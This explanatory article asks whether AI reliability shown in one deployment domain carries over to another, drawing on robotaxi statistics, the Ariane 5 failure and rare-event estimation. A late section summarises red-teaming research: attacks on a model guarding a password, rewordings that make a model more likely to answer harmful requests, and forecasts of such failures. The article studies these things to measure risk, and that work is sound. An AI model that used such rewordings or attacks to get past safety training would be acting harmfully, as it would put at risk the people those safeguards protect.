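# Whether AI reliability shown in tested deployments carries over to new domains

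## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable, and under which conditions?

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it does its task without failure under stated conditions of use. Developers estimate it from tests and from service records, such as the miles driven by a fleet of driverless taxis or the scans read by a diagnostic program. Each record comes from a particular domain, meaning a set of conditions of use: the places, people, tasks, weather and rules, and how often each situation arises. A company that takes its system to another city or hospital, or sells it for other work, usually wants to apply the old figure there. When reliability measured in one domain carries over to another, this is called transfer.

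Software engineers were already using statistics in the 1980s to study whether reliability shown in testing carries over to new conditions. Machine learning researchers study this problem as distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) brought the problem to public attention. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) dates the first commercial robotaxi, from the company Waymo, to December 2018. The problem is harder for general-purpose models because companies offer them for an open-ended range of tasks, with no fixed domain.

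### Failure and reliability

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined a failure as a run's output not conforming to the requirements. A correct output that arrives too late also counts. They reserved "fault" for the flaw in the program that programmers must correct to prevent the failure from recurring.

Assessors have to decide what the requirements are. For a self-driving car, they may count crashes, deaths, near misses or disengagements (moments when a human takes over), and the rate of one is weak evidence about the rates of the others. The choice is even harder for language models. A factual answer is often plainly right or wrong, but the proper tone of an email depends on who is sending it, and a refusal to answer may or may not count as a failure. The people or programs that judge the results also make mistakes.

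The US standards agency NIST uses an international definition of reliability that includes a time interval and the words "under given conditions". For language models, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) replaces the time interval with a number of future tasks. If each task fails with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of completing n tasks in a row without failure is (1 − f)ⁿ.

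A complete reliability claim therefore has to state several conditions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a hypothetical example of a customer-support assistant. A company would accept a particular version of the assistant, handling one billing dispute per conversation for a specified population of customers, only if its failure rate is below 2.5% with 95% confidence. Only failures above a set severity count, and the decision lapses after a set period. The failure rate would have no clear meaning if the population of customers were not specified.

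### Capability and safety are different things

Capability is what a system can do at its best, while reliability is how consistently it does it. An agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions) that completes a hard job once in five attempts is capable of the job but only 20% reliable at it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Its reliability score combines several properties, such as whether an agent gets the same result twice and whether its stated confidence matches its success, so the score can't be read as a probability of failure. The paper also predates the models of late 2026. The distinction between capability and reliability does not depend on this score, because a system with modest capabilities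 can be more reliable within its limits than a highly capable one.

Many benchmarks consist of deliberately hard questions, which help reveal a system's weaknesses. But error rates on these benchmarks are a poor estimate of how often a user will encounter those weaknesses, unless the mix of questions resembles the user's own or the analyst corrects for the difference.

Safety differs from reliability because it concerns harm. A system that rarely fails is unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and a car that pulls over whenever its sensors return something odd may be quite safe but too unreliable to be useful as a taxi. Accidents can happen even when every part works. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe the case of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded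 during descent. The software treated these signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs and software had both performed correctly. When every failure an assessor counts is itself a serious accident, however, the same statistics can be used to measure both reliability and safety. This is usually the case with robotaxi crashes.

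### The operational profile

Musa and Ackerman assumed that inputs reach a program at random, some more often than others. The operational profile lists these inputs with their relative frequencies. For a robotaxi, it would include unprotected left turns, school zones, fog and double-parked vans, each with its share of trips.

Regulation of automated vehicles relies on a related idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the vehicle to work. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft rules' emphasis on defining this domain. Zhao and colleagues point out that an operational design domain amounts to an operational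 profile without how often each condition occurs. A vehicle can therefore have very different failure rates in two cities that both fall within its domain.

The reason is a short piece of arithmetic. Divide everything that a system meets into situations 1 to n. Let p be the share of uses in which a situation arises, and f the share of those uses in which the system fails. Then

failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

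The f terms describe how the system performs in each situation, and the p terms describe the domain. Because each f is multiplied by a p, the system has no overall failure rate independent of the domain.

A hypothetical vehicle fails on 1 in 1,000,000 ordinary trips and on 1 in 100 trips that meet a flooded road. Floods affect 1 trip in 100,000 in city A and 1 in 1,000 in city B.

| | City A | City B |
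|---|---|---|
| Trips that meet a flood, per million | 10 | 1,000 |
| Failures on ordinary trips, per million trips | about 1 | about 1 |
| Failures on flooded roads, per million trips | 0.1 | 10 |
| All failures, per million trips | about 1.1 | about 11 |

The vehicle is the same in both columns and its failure rate is ten times as high in the second. In city A floods account for one failure in eleven, so an engineer there could reasonably put them low on the list of things to fix. In city B they account for ten in eleven. Over 100,000 trips the chance of no failure at all is about 90% in city A and 33% in city B. (Robotaxis have met the real hazard, in San Antonio.)

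A language model's reliability also depends on the questions it is asked. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. Zhao reports scores of 90.9% on the first set and 55.2% on the second. A user who draws nine questions in ten from the first set would get about 87% right answers, while one who draws nine in ten from the second would get about 59%. These mixes are illustrative, since nobody measured what real users ask, but the range is wide for a single unchanged model.

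The same calculation shows why a count of known bugs is a bad guide to reliability. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. These rates depend on how the software is used, so a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years under one pattern of use may cause one every week under another.

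The formula lets an analyst carry each f from city A to city B only if the situation is the same in both places. "Flooded road" may mean ankle-deep water in one city and a fast-moving creek in the other, in which case f differs too and the entry needs to be split. With language models, it is hard to know where to stop splitting. Zhao cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing and that a person would call one situation.

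### How a domain can change

The two cities differ only in how often each situation occurs. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and it is the mildest case because the old data still contain examples of every situation in the new domain. With enough examples, an analyst can reweight the old results to match the new frequencies.

In a second kind of change, concept shift, the situation looks the same but the right response is different. Most of the United States allows a right turn on a red light after a stop, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. A vehicle that kept making these turns in New York City would break the law. Its f would rise because the definition of failure had changed, even though its behaviour had not. Reweighting trips from elsewhere would not reveal this without knowledge of the local rule.

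The new domain may also contain situations that the old one never did, such as snow for a system with a record only from the desert. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, treat this as a mismatch of supports, where a domain's support is roughly the range of situations that can occur in it. They show that the usual measure of concept shift can then take any value, because the old data do not determine the right answer for situations absent from the old domain. Their method compares each new situation with nearby old ones, and it bounds the error only if the system's outputs do not change too abruptly between neighbours. A short record can also miss situations that are possible but rare in the old domain. Ten thousand trips in city A would most likely include no flood, and the engineers would then know as little about floods as if the city had none.

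People also adapt to the system. Pedestrians who learn that a robotaxi always yields may step out in front of it more often, and users who come to trust a model may bring it harder questions and check fewer answers. Dulac and colleagues describe an example from the decision to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger. The joints of its boosters had a second sealing ring as a backup, which convinced the decision makers that the Shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather even if the first ring failed. The first ring did fail, and the second failed as a result. Confidence in the equipment had helped to put it in the conditions where it was weakest. A good record can shift the p terms in this way, and the effect is hard to test for in advance because people adapt only once they have seen the system at work.

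Unlike these changes, which happen around the system, an update changes the system itself. It can lower one f term and raise another, even though the profile may stay the same. For a language model, Zhao counts changes to the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents, the filters and the routing of requests as updates, along with changes to the model's weights. A change in how failures are judged can also move the measured rate, even when the system and domain stay the same. Companies often make several of these changes at once. If a robotaxi arrives in a new city with new software and its crash rate doubles, no one can tell from the rate alone whether the streets or the software caused the increase.

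### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that had worked well on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had asked for it to keep running more than ten years earlier, so that crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, and this had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality. The Board presumed this was because nobody wanted to alter software that worked.

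During those seconds the program converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in such conversions. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large margin. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the number exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit, which ran identical software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit also sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that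 had not happened.

In the sum, f for this situation was 1 on both rockets, because the unit stopped whenever the number grew too large. But p was zero on every Ariane 4 flight and close to 1 on Ariane 5. More Ariane 4 flights would have made the record longer without revealing the flaw.

A test with the Ariane 5 trajectory could have found the software fault before the flight. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested against it. In 1992 they also decided to use a simulated unit in the full-system trials, partly because they regarded the real one as already qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted their technical reasons but saw "a definite risk" in taking "previous use on Ariane 4" as validation. When investigators later ran the software on the ground with the real trajectory, it failed just as it had in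 flight. The Board recommended that specifications and tests include trajectory data, and that engineers list every unstated assumption in the flight software about its input values and check each one against the equipment's limits.

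## How much can a clean record prove in the setting where it was earned?

Ariane 5 failed in conditions that Ariane 4 had never flown in. But even when the system and its conditions stay the same, a run of successes is compatible with a range of failure rates. The width of that range depends mainly on the length of the run.

### The rule of three

If tasks fail independently with probability f, the chance of n clean tasks in a row, (1 − f)ⁿ, shrinks as f grows. After such a run, the 95% upper confidence bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

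(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −2.996. For small f, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

After n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean tasks and about 0.1% after 3,000. The rule is slightly too high for short runs. For ten clean tasks it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.7.

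The bound means that if the failure rate were above 3/n, a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. To get a probability for the rate itself, an assessor also needs a starting opinion about which rates are plausible.

Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, but if only 300 of them are elderly, the bound for elderly patients is 1 in 100. The same applies to each condition in an operational profile. In the hypothetical city A, where 10 trips in a million meet a flooded road, the bound on the overall failure rate after a million clean trips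 would be 3 per million. Only about ten of those trips would meet a flood, so the failure rate on flooded roads could still be as high as 26%.

### Counting miles and deaths

For vehicles, failures per mile is a more natural measure. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failures in m miles is e^(−λm), and the 95% upper bound on λ is again 3/m. One observed failure raises the bound to 4.74/m, and two raise it to 6.30/m.

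*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars. Its human benchmark, the failure rate the cars had to match, was the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Today's much larger robotaxi fleets could cover the same distance sooner.

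| Deaths observed | 95% bound after 100 million miles (deaths per 100 million) | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |

A single death therefore adds 160 million miles to the requirement. Driving on after a death until the bound looks good enough also makes the test easier to pass. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing at 275 million miles. If the company may try again at 435 million miles after one death, the fleet's chance of passing at either point rises to about 7.6%, so an assessor should fix the stopping rule before the test starts.

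Cars that are safer than human drivers can also fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has only about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has about a 74% chance.

For more common failures, the required distance is modest. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate. But a real fleet is unlikely to drive that far without a crash.

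Showing that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing it is no worse, unless the car is much safer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, it would cause about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54. Chance alone makes a count of this size vary by six or seven, so the gap is only just large enough to be statistically significant, and half of all such tests would fail to detect it. Detecting the improvement 80% of the time would take more than 11 billion miles. The required mileage grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, reaching 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement. Detecting the same 20% improvement in reported crashes takes 65 million miles, which is one reason to compare crashes before deaths.

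The human death rate is neither exact nor fixed, although these figures assume it is both. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It also includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average, so leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the required mileage. Police and insurers never hear of many minor crashes, so the recorded human crash rate is lower than the true one.

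### The limits argued in 1993

Aircraft engineers had met a harder version of this problem decades earlier. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft had to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. The death rate from human driving is about 270 times that limit, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before its first failure, which is 1.14 million years for one unit or 114 years for 10,000 units running at once. Even then, one failure would be too few for a firm estimate.

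Reliability growth models, which extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs, do not remove the need for impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 during debugging. According to the model, the program would reach the target of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input after the removal of 23 bugs, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written programs side by side does not solve the problem either, because the method relies on the programs failing independently, and confirming that at such low rates would require another impossibly long test.

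One exception is a system that receives only one input a day. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it cannot be sped up this way. Testers also have to judge whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after looking at a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice and the record of earlier products. Combining these sources supports stronger claims than testing alone, but in their view still falls far short of the strictest requirements. They accepted that engineers might build a system that meets those requirements, but argued that nobody would know it did until it had been in use for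 a very long time. One response is to demand less of the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let designers assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical programs, so other protection had to provide any further reliability needed.

Later readers took this as a fixed numerical limit on what can be shown about software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected that reading, because the limit depends on the system, the claim and the confidence required. Testing a large fleet of self-driving cars could show, with difficulty, that its death rate is as low as that of human drivers, but not that it is a thousand times lower.

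### Adding what engineers already know

Developers know something about a vehicle before it drives on public roads, but the rule of three doesn't use that knowledge. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) used Bayesian inference to combine it with the results of road tests. Bayesian inference starts from a prior (a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates) and updates it with the evidence.

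A full prior requires many guesses, so they ask the assessor for little more than a probability that the vehicle meets its engineering goal. In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. They then search all the priors that fit this probability for the one least favourable to the vehicle. With a clean record, the worst case is a vehicle that either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than human drivers.

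Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before the test that the vehicle meets the goal. The odds in its favour start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. Each clean mile is slightly more likely if the vehicle meets the goal than if it has the human death rate. As a result, m clean miles multiply the odds by e^((p − g)m), where p is the human death rate per mile and g is the goal. Reaching 95% confidence therefore takes 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts at 10% confidence, the odds have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

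The same formula gives about 273 million miles for an assessor who starts at even odds, and zero for one who is already 95% confident. The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the prior, so the argument depends on whether anyone can justify 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the confidence could come from a simple backup system that uses no machine learning, brings the car to a safe stop, and can be verified by established methods. Records of how often similar designs succeeded would also help. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people rarely collect such records, for example of how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false. Without them, the 90% figure rests mostly on the developer's opinion.

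A strong prior can also increase the driving needed after a failure. To show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues need 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets its goal. In their worst case after a death, a vehicle that meets its goal is practically perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this vehicle doesn't meet it. Under their method, no amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

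Statisticians disagree about whether to be this cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommends a full prior that uses all the available information. When there are no failures, supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting answers. A uniform prior gives a 95% bound of about 3/n, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1.9/n. Caution can also lead to worse decisions later. A hospital that treats the upper bound on a new device's failure rate as its expected rate may keep an older device that is worse. Zhao and colleagues object that a full prior adds assumptions nobody can defend, and with few or no failures those assumptions largely determine the answer. Their approach seems better for deciding whether a vehicle has met a safety threshold, but a best estimate is more useful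 for choosing between two options that both carry risks.

### What software updates do to the record

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent and that neither the system nor its operational profile changes. Trials are often only roughly independent. If 100 robotaxis running the same software drive through the same storm, their trips are closer to one trial than to 100. A crash that kills two people adds two to the death count but is one event. When failures cluster like this, n overstates the evidence. A change of season or customers alters the profile, so a record from summer may not hold in winter.

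Frequent updates break the assumption of an unchanged system. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars covers about 22 million miles a year. With an update every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. A month without a death would give an upper bound of about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. Pooling the miles of all versions would only bound their average failure rate, weighted by miles driven. The newest version could be much worse than that average.

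To count miles driven by earlier versions in full, engineers have to argue that each update leaves the system at least as reliable as before. This is plausible for a small, well-understood repair, but not in general. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that some large programs reach a stage where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a backup system that stays the same could keep the overall failure rate roughly constant. However, each new version of the driving software may make different errors for the backup to catch. Zhao and colleagues also show how to give an earlier version's miles partial credit.

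### Testing chosen scenarios

Many developers prefer to test hard situations directly, in simulators or on closed tracks, rather than wait for them to occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice has no sound rule for when to stop testing. Developers often measure coverage, the share of listed scenarios that they have tested. But speeds, distances and weather vary continuously, so the list depends on how someone chose to divide them into scenarios. Even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because estimating it also requires an operational profile.

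Testing chosen scenarios can find faults in rare situations more reliably than random driving, but it can be less reliable for faults in common ones. If 10,000 tests are divided equally among 100 kinds of scenario, each kind gets 100 tests. A fault that causes failure in 1% of cases of one kind then has a 63% chance of being found. If the fault affects only flooded roads, and these make up 1 in 100,000 situations, random driving has about a 0.1% chance of finding it in 10,000 situations. If it affects left turns, and these make up a fifth of situations, random driving is almost certain to find it.

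Long tests are easier to run in simulation, and Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. The results are useful only if the simulator is realistic, so Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether simulated and real tests give similar failure rates. In their illustration, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). The check requires a 95% chance that the true rates are within two percentage points of each other. The chance here is about 83%, so the simulator fails. A simulator that produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) passes.

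This check works poorly for rare failures. If 500 road scenarios produce no crashes, a simulator in which the car never crashes will match that result perfectly, even though the true crash rate could be as high as 0.6% per scenario by the rule of three.

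## Why do rare events make a past record a weak guide?

Two systems can have the same failure rate over the same distance, one because of a few common faults and the other because of thousands of rare ones. Engineers can use testing to find and fix common faults quickly. The tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together cause a large share of serious failures. A system whose failures come mostly from the tail keeps failing in new ways, so its past failures give engineers little help in preventing the next ones.

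### Few triggers or many

Philip Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two hypothetical self-driving cars. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, assumed that each car meets an unsafe surprise about once per million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. One car has 100 equally common triggers for these surprises, and the other has 100,000 equally common triggers.

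| | Car with 100 triggers | Car with 100,000 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one trigger | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Triggers seen at least once | 100 | about 995 |
| Triggers seen exactly once | about 0 | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every trigger seen | no triggers left | 1.01 million |

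Both cars have about 1,000 surprises during the test. For the car with 100 triggers, fixing every trigger seen in the test almost certainly removes all 100. For the other car, engineers fix ten times as many triggers, but the distance between surprises increases by only 1%. They would need to drive about 69 billion miles to find half of the triggers and so halve the failure rate.

Some real triggers are more common than others, and testing finds the common ones first, so progress is fast at first and then slows. The calculation also assumes that every fix works. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, warns that retraining sometimes fails to correct a behaviour, and suspects this is a particular problem for cars that rely on a single neural network from sensors to steering.

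Rare situations often consist of ordinary things in an unusual combination. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features, and ten features with five possible values each give almost 10 million combinations.

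In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) considered a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road testing. A hazard that arises once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in the data and a 90% chance of never appearing in the road tests. If there are many such hazards, finding enough of them before launch may cost more than any company can afford. Koopman and Wagner therefore propose that companies launch once they have good grounds to expect acceptable safety, then investigate every near miss and fix its cause. This works best if near misses are much more common than crashes.

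A system can face many rare situations without failing in many of them, however. A driver who has never seen a mattress on a highway can still steer around one. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, argue that neural networks trained on driving data from large fleets can similarly respond sensibly to odd pedestrians and construction zones without explicit programming. They offer little data for this, and they accept that a network trained only to imitate human drivers can struggle with cases that are scarce in its data. Evaluators therefore have to measure how heavy the tail of failures is for each system, and the number of triggers seen exactly once is a good place to start.

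### Estimating what nobody has seen

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to do this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next trial is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trials

If we pick a trip at random from a fleet's record, the chance that no other trip in the record is of the same kind is the number of kinds the fleet has met exactly once, divided by the total number of trips. The fleet's next trip is in almost the same position as the one we picked, so this fraction also estimates the chance that the next trip will be of a kind the fleet has never met.

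Suppose a robotaxi fleet has made a million trips and met 400 kinds of situation exactly once. The estimated chance that its next trip involves a new kind of situation is then 400 in a million, or 0.04%. If the fleet makes 100,000 trips a day, about 40 of them will involve something new to it. Many of those trips may go well, since the estimate covers new situations and not failures.

The formula gives different estimates for Koopman's two cars, which the failure count could not distinguish. In a billion miles, the car with 100,000 triggers met about 990 of them exactly once, so its estimated rate is 0.99 new surprises per million miles. That is almost exactly the rate that remains after the fixes. For the car with 100 triggers, the estimate is close to zero.

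*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a theorem that puts the estimate within about half a percentage point of the truth, with 95% confidence, for a million independent trips. The true figure in the fleet example could then be as high as 0.55%, or 550 trips a day. The guarantee is this loose because it has to hold for every possible mix of situations. The usual error is far smaller, since chance alone would typically change a count of 400 by 20 or less.

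Software testers use the same idea. *STADS* (2018) treats each test input as an animal caught in the field and each program behaviour as a species. If testing has exposed no errors, any error would be a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the next input is then no more likely to expose an error than to reveal a new species.

The Good–Turing estimate of how much is unfamiliar depends on how finely the analyst sorts situations into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. With even finer categories, about 95% of the total probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. Broad categories understate how much is unfamiliar. But if the categories are fine enough, every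 situation is unique and the estimate rises to 100%, so someone has to judge which differences affect the system.

The formula also assumes that trips are independent. If 50 robotaxis meet the same parade in one afternoon, the parade counts as a kind of event seen 50 times instead of once, which makes the estimate too low.

The estimate doesn't apply in a new domain, because it assumes that the next trip comes from the same mix of situations as the earlier ones. If the fleet has driven only in a desert city, none of the 400 kinds involves snow. On a winter day in a northern city, all 100,000 trips could be of a new kind, while the old estimate would still be 40. The company can't calculate a new estimate for the northern city until the fleet has made enough trips there.

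### Forecasting the worst case

Good–Turing estimates how often something new will happen, but not how bad it will be. For that, statisticians use extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements.

A language model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of answering it, which shows up only if someone sends the same request many times. This probability differs from one request to another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured it for each request in a small test set and used the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

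Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor, which is 0.75 in the hypothetical example below.

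| Number of queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer to any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 340 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries could measure the first two rows but would have to forecast the rest. The most dangerous of those 1,000 queries would look safe after being run a few hundred times, but the most dangerous of a million queries would not.

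Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, some with only 100 queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

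These forecasts are useful, but they cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular instruction for making chlorine gas, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The test queries always came from the same source as the queries in the forecast, so the experiments did not cover a change of domain.

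In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found that the method can fail badly on real prompts. They took prompts from real users that were marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

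One study traced part of the problem to rare kinds of input. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line fitted to its scores described only the milder prompts. No method of fitting the line can correct this if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones.

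When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test set only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set from the others, the squared error of the forecasts rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two domains can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. So even if a company shows that its new customers are broadly similar to its old ones, the worst failures may still be different.

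Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 14 in a simple navigation game. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and training for a new domain requires samples from that domain.

### Measuring rare outputs directly

Another approach is to make the rare failure common, measure it, and correct for the change. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the rare output, then gives each one less weight to correct for the deliberate search. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extends it to values that did not occur. Importance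 sampling worked better in the small models tested, and both methods beat random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and reweighted them. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 313 harmful requests once each using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of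 them.

The model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but harmless rewording raised this to 19% for the worst of 25 versions. A new group of users who ask for the same things in different words could therefore see a very different failure rate.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random into test and deployment sets, so both sets contained many versions of the same requests. That made the worst case much easier to predict than it would be for new users.

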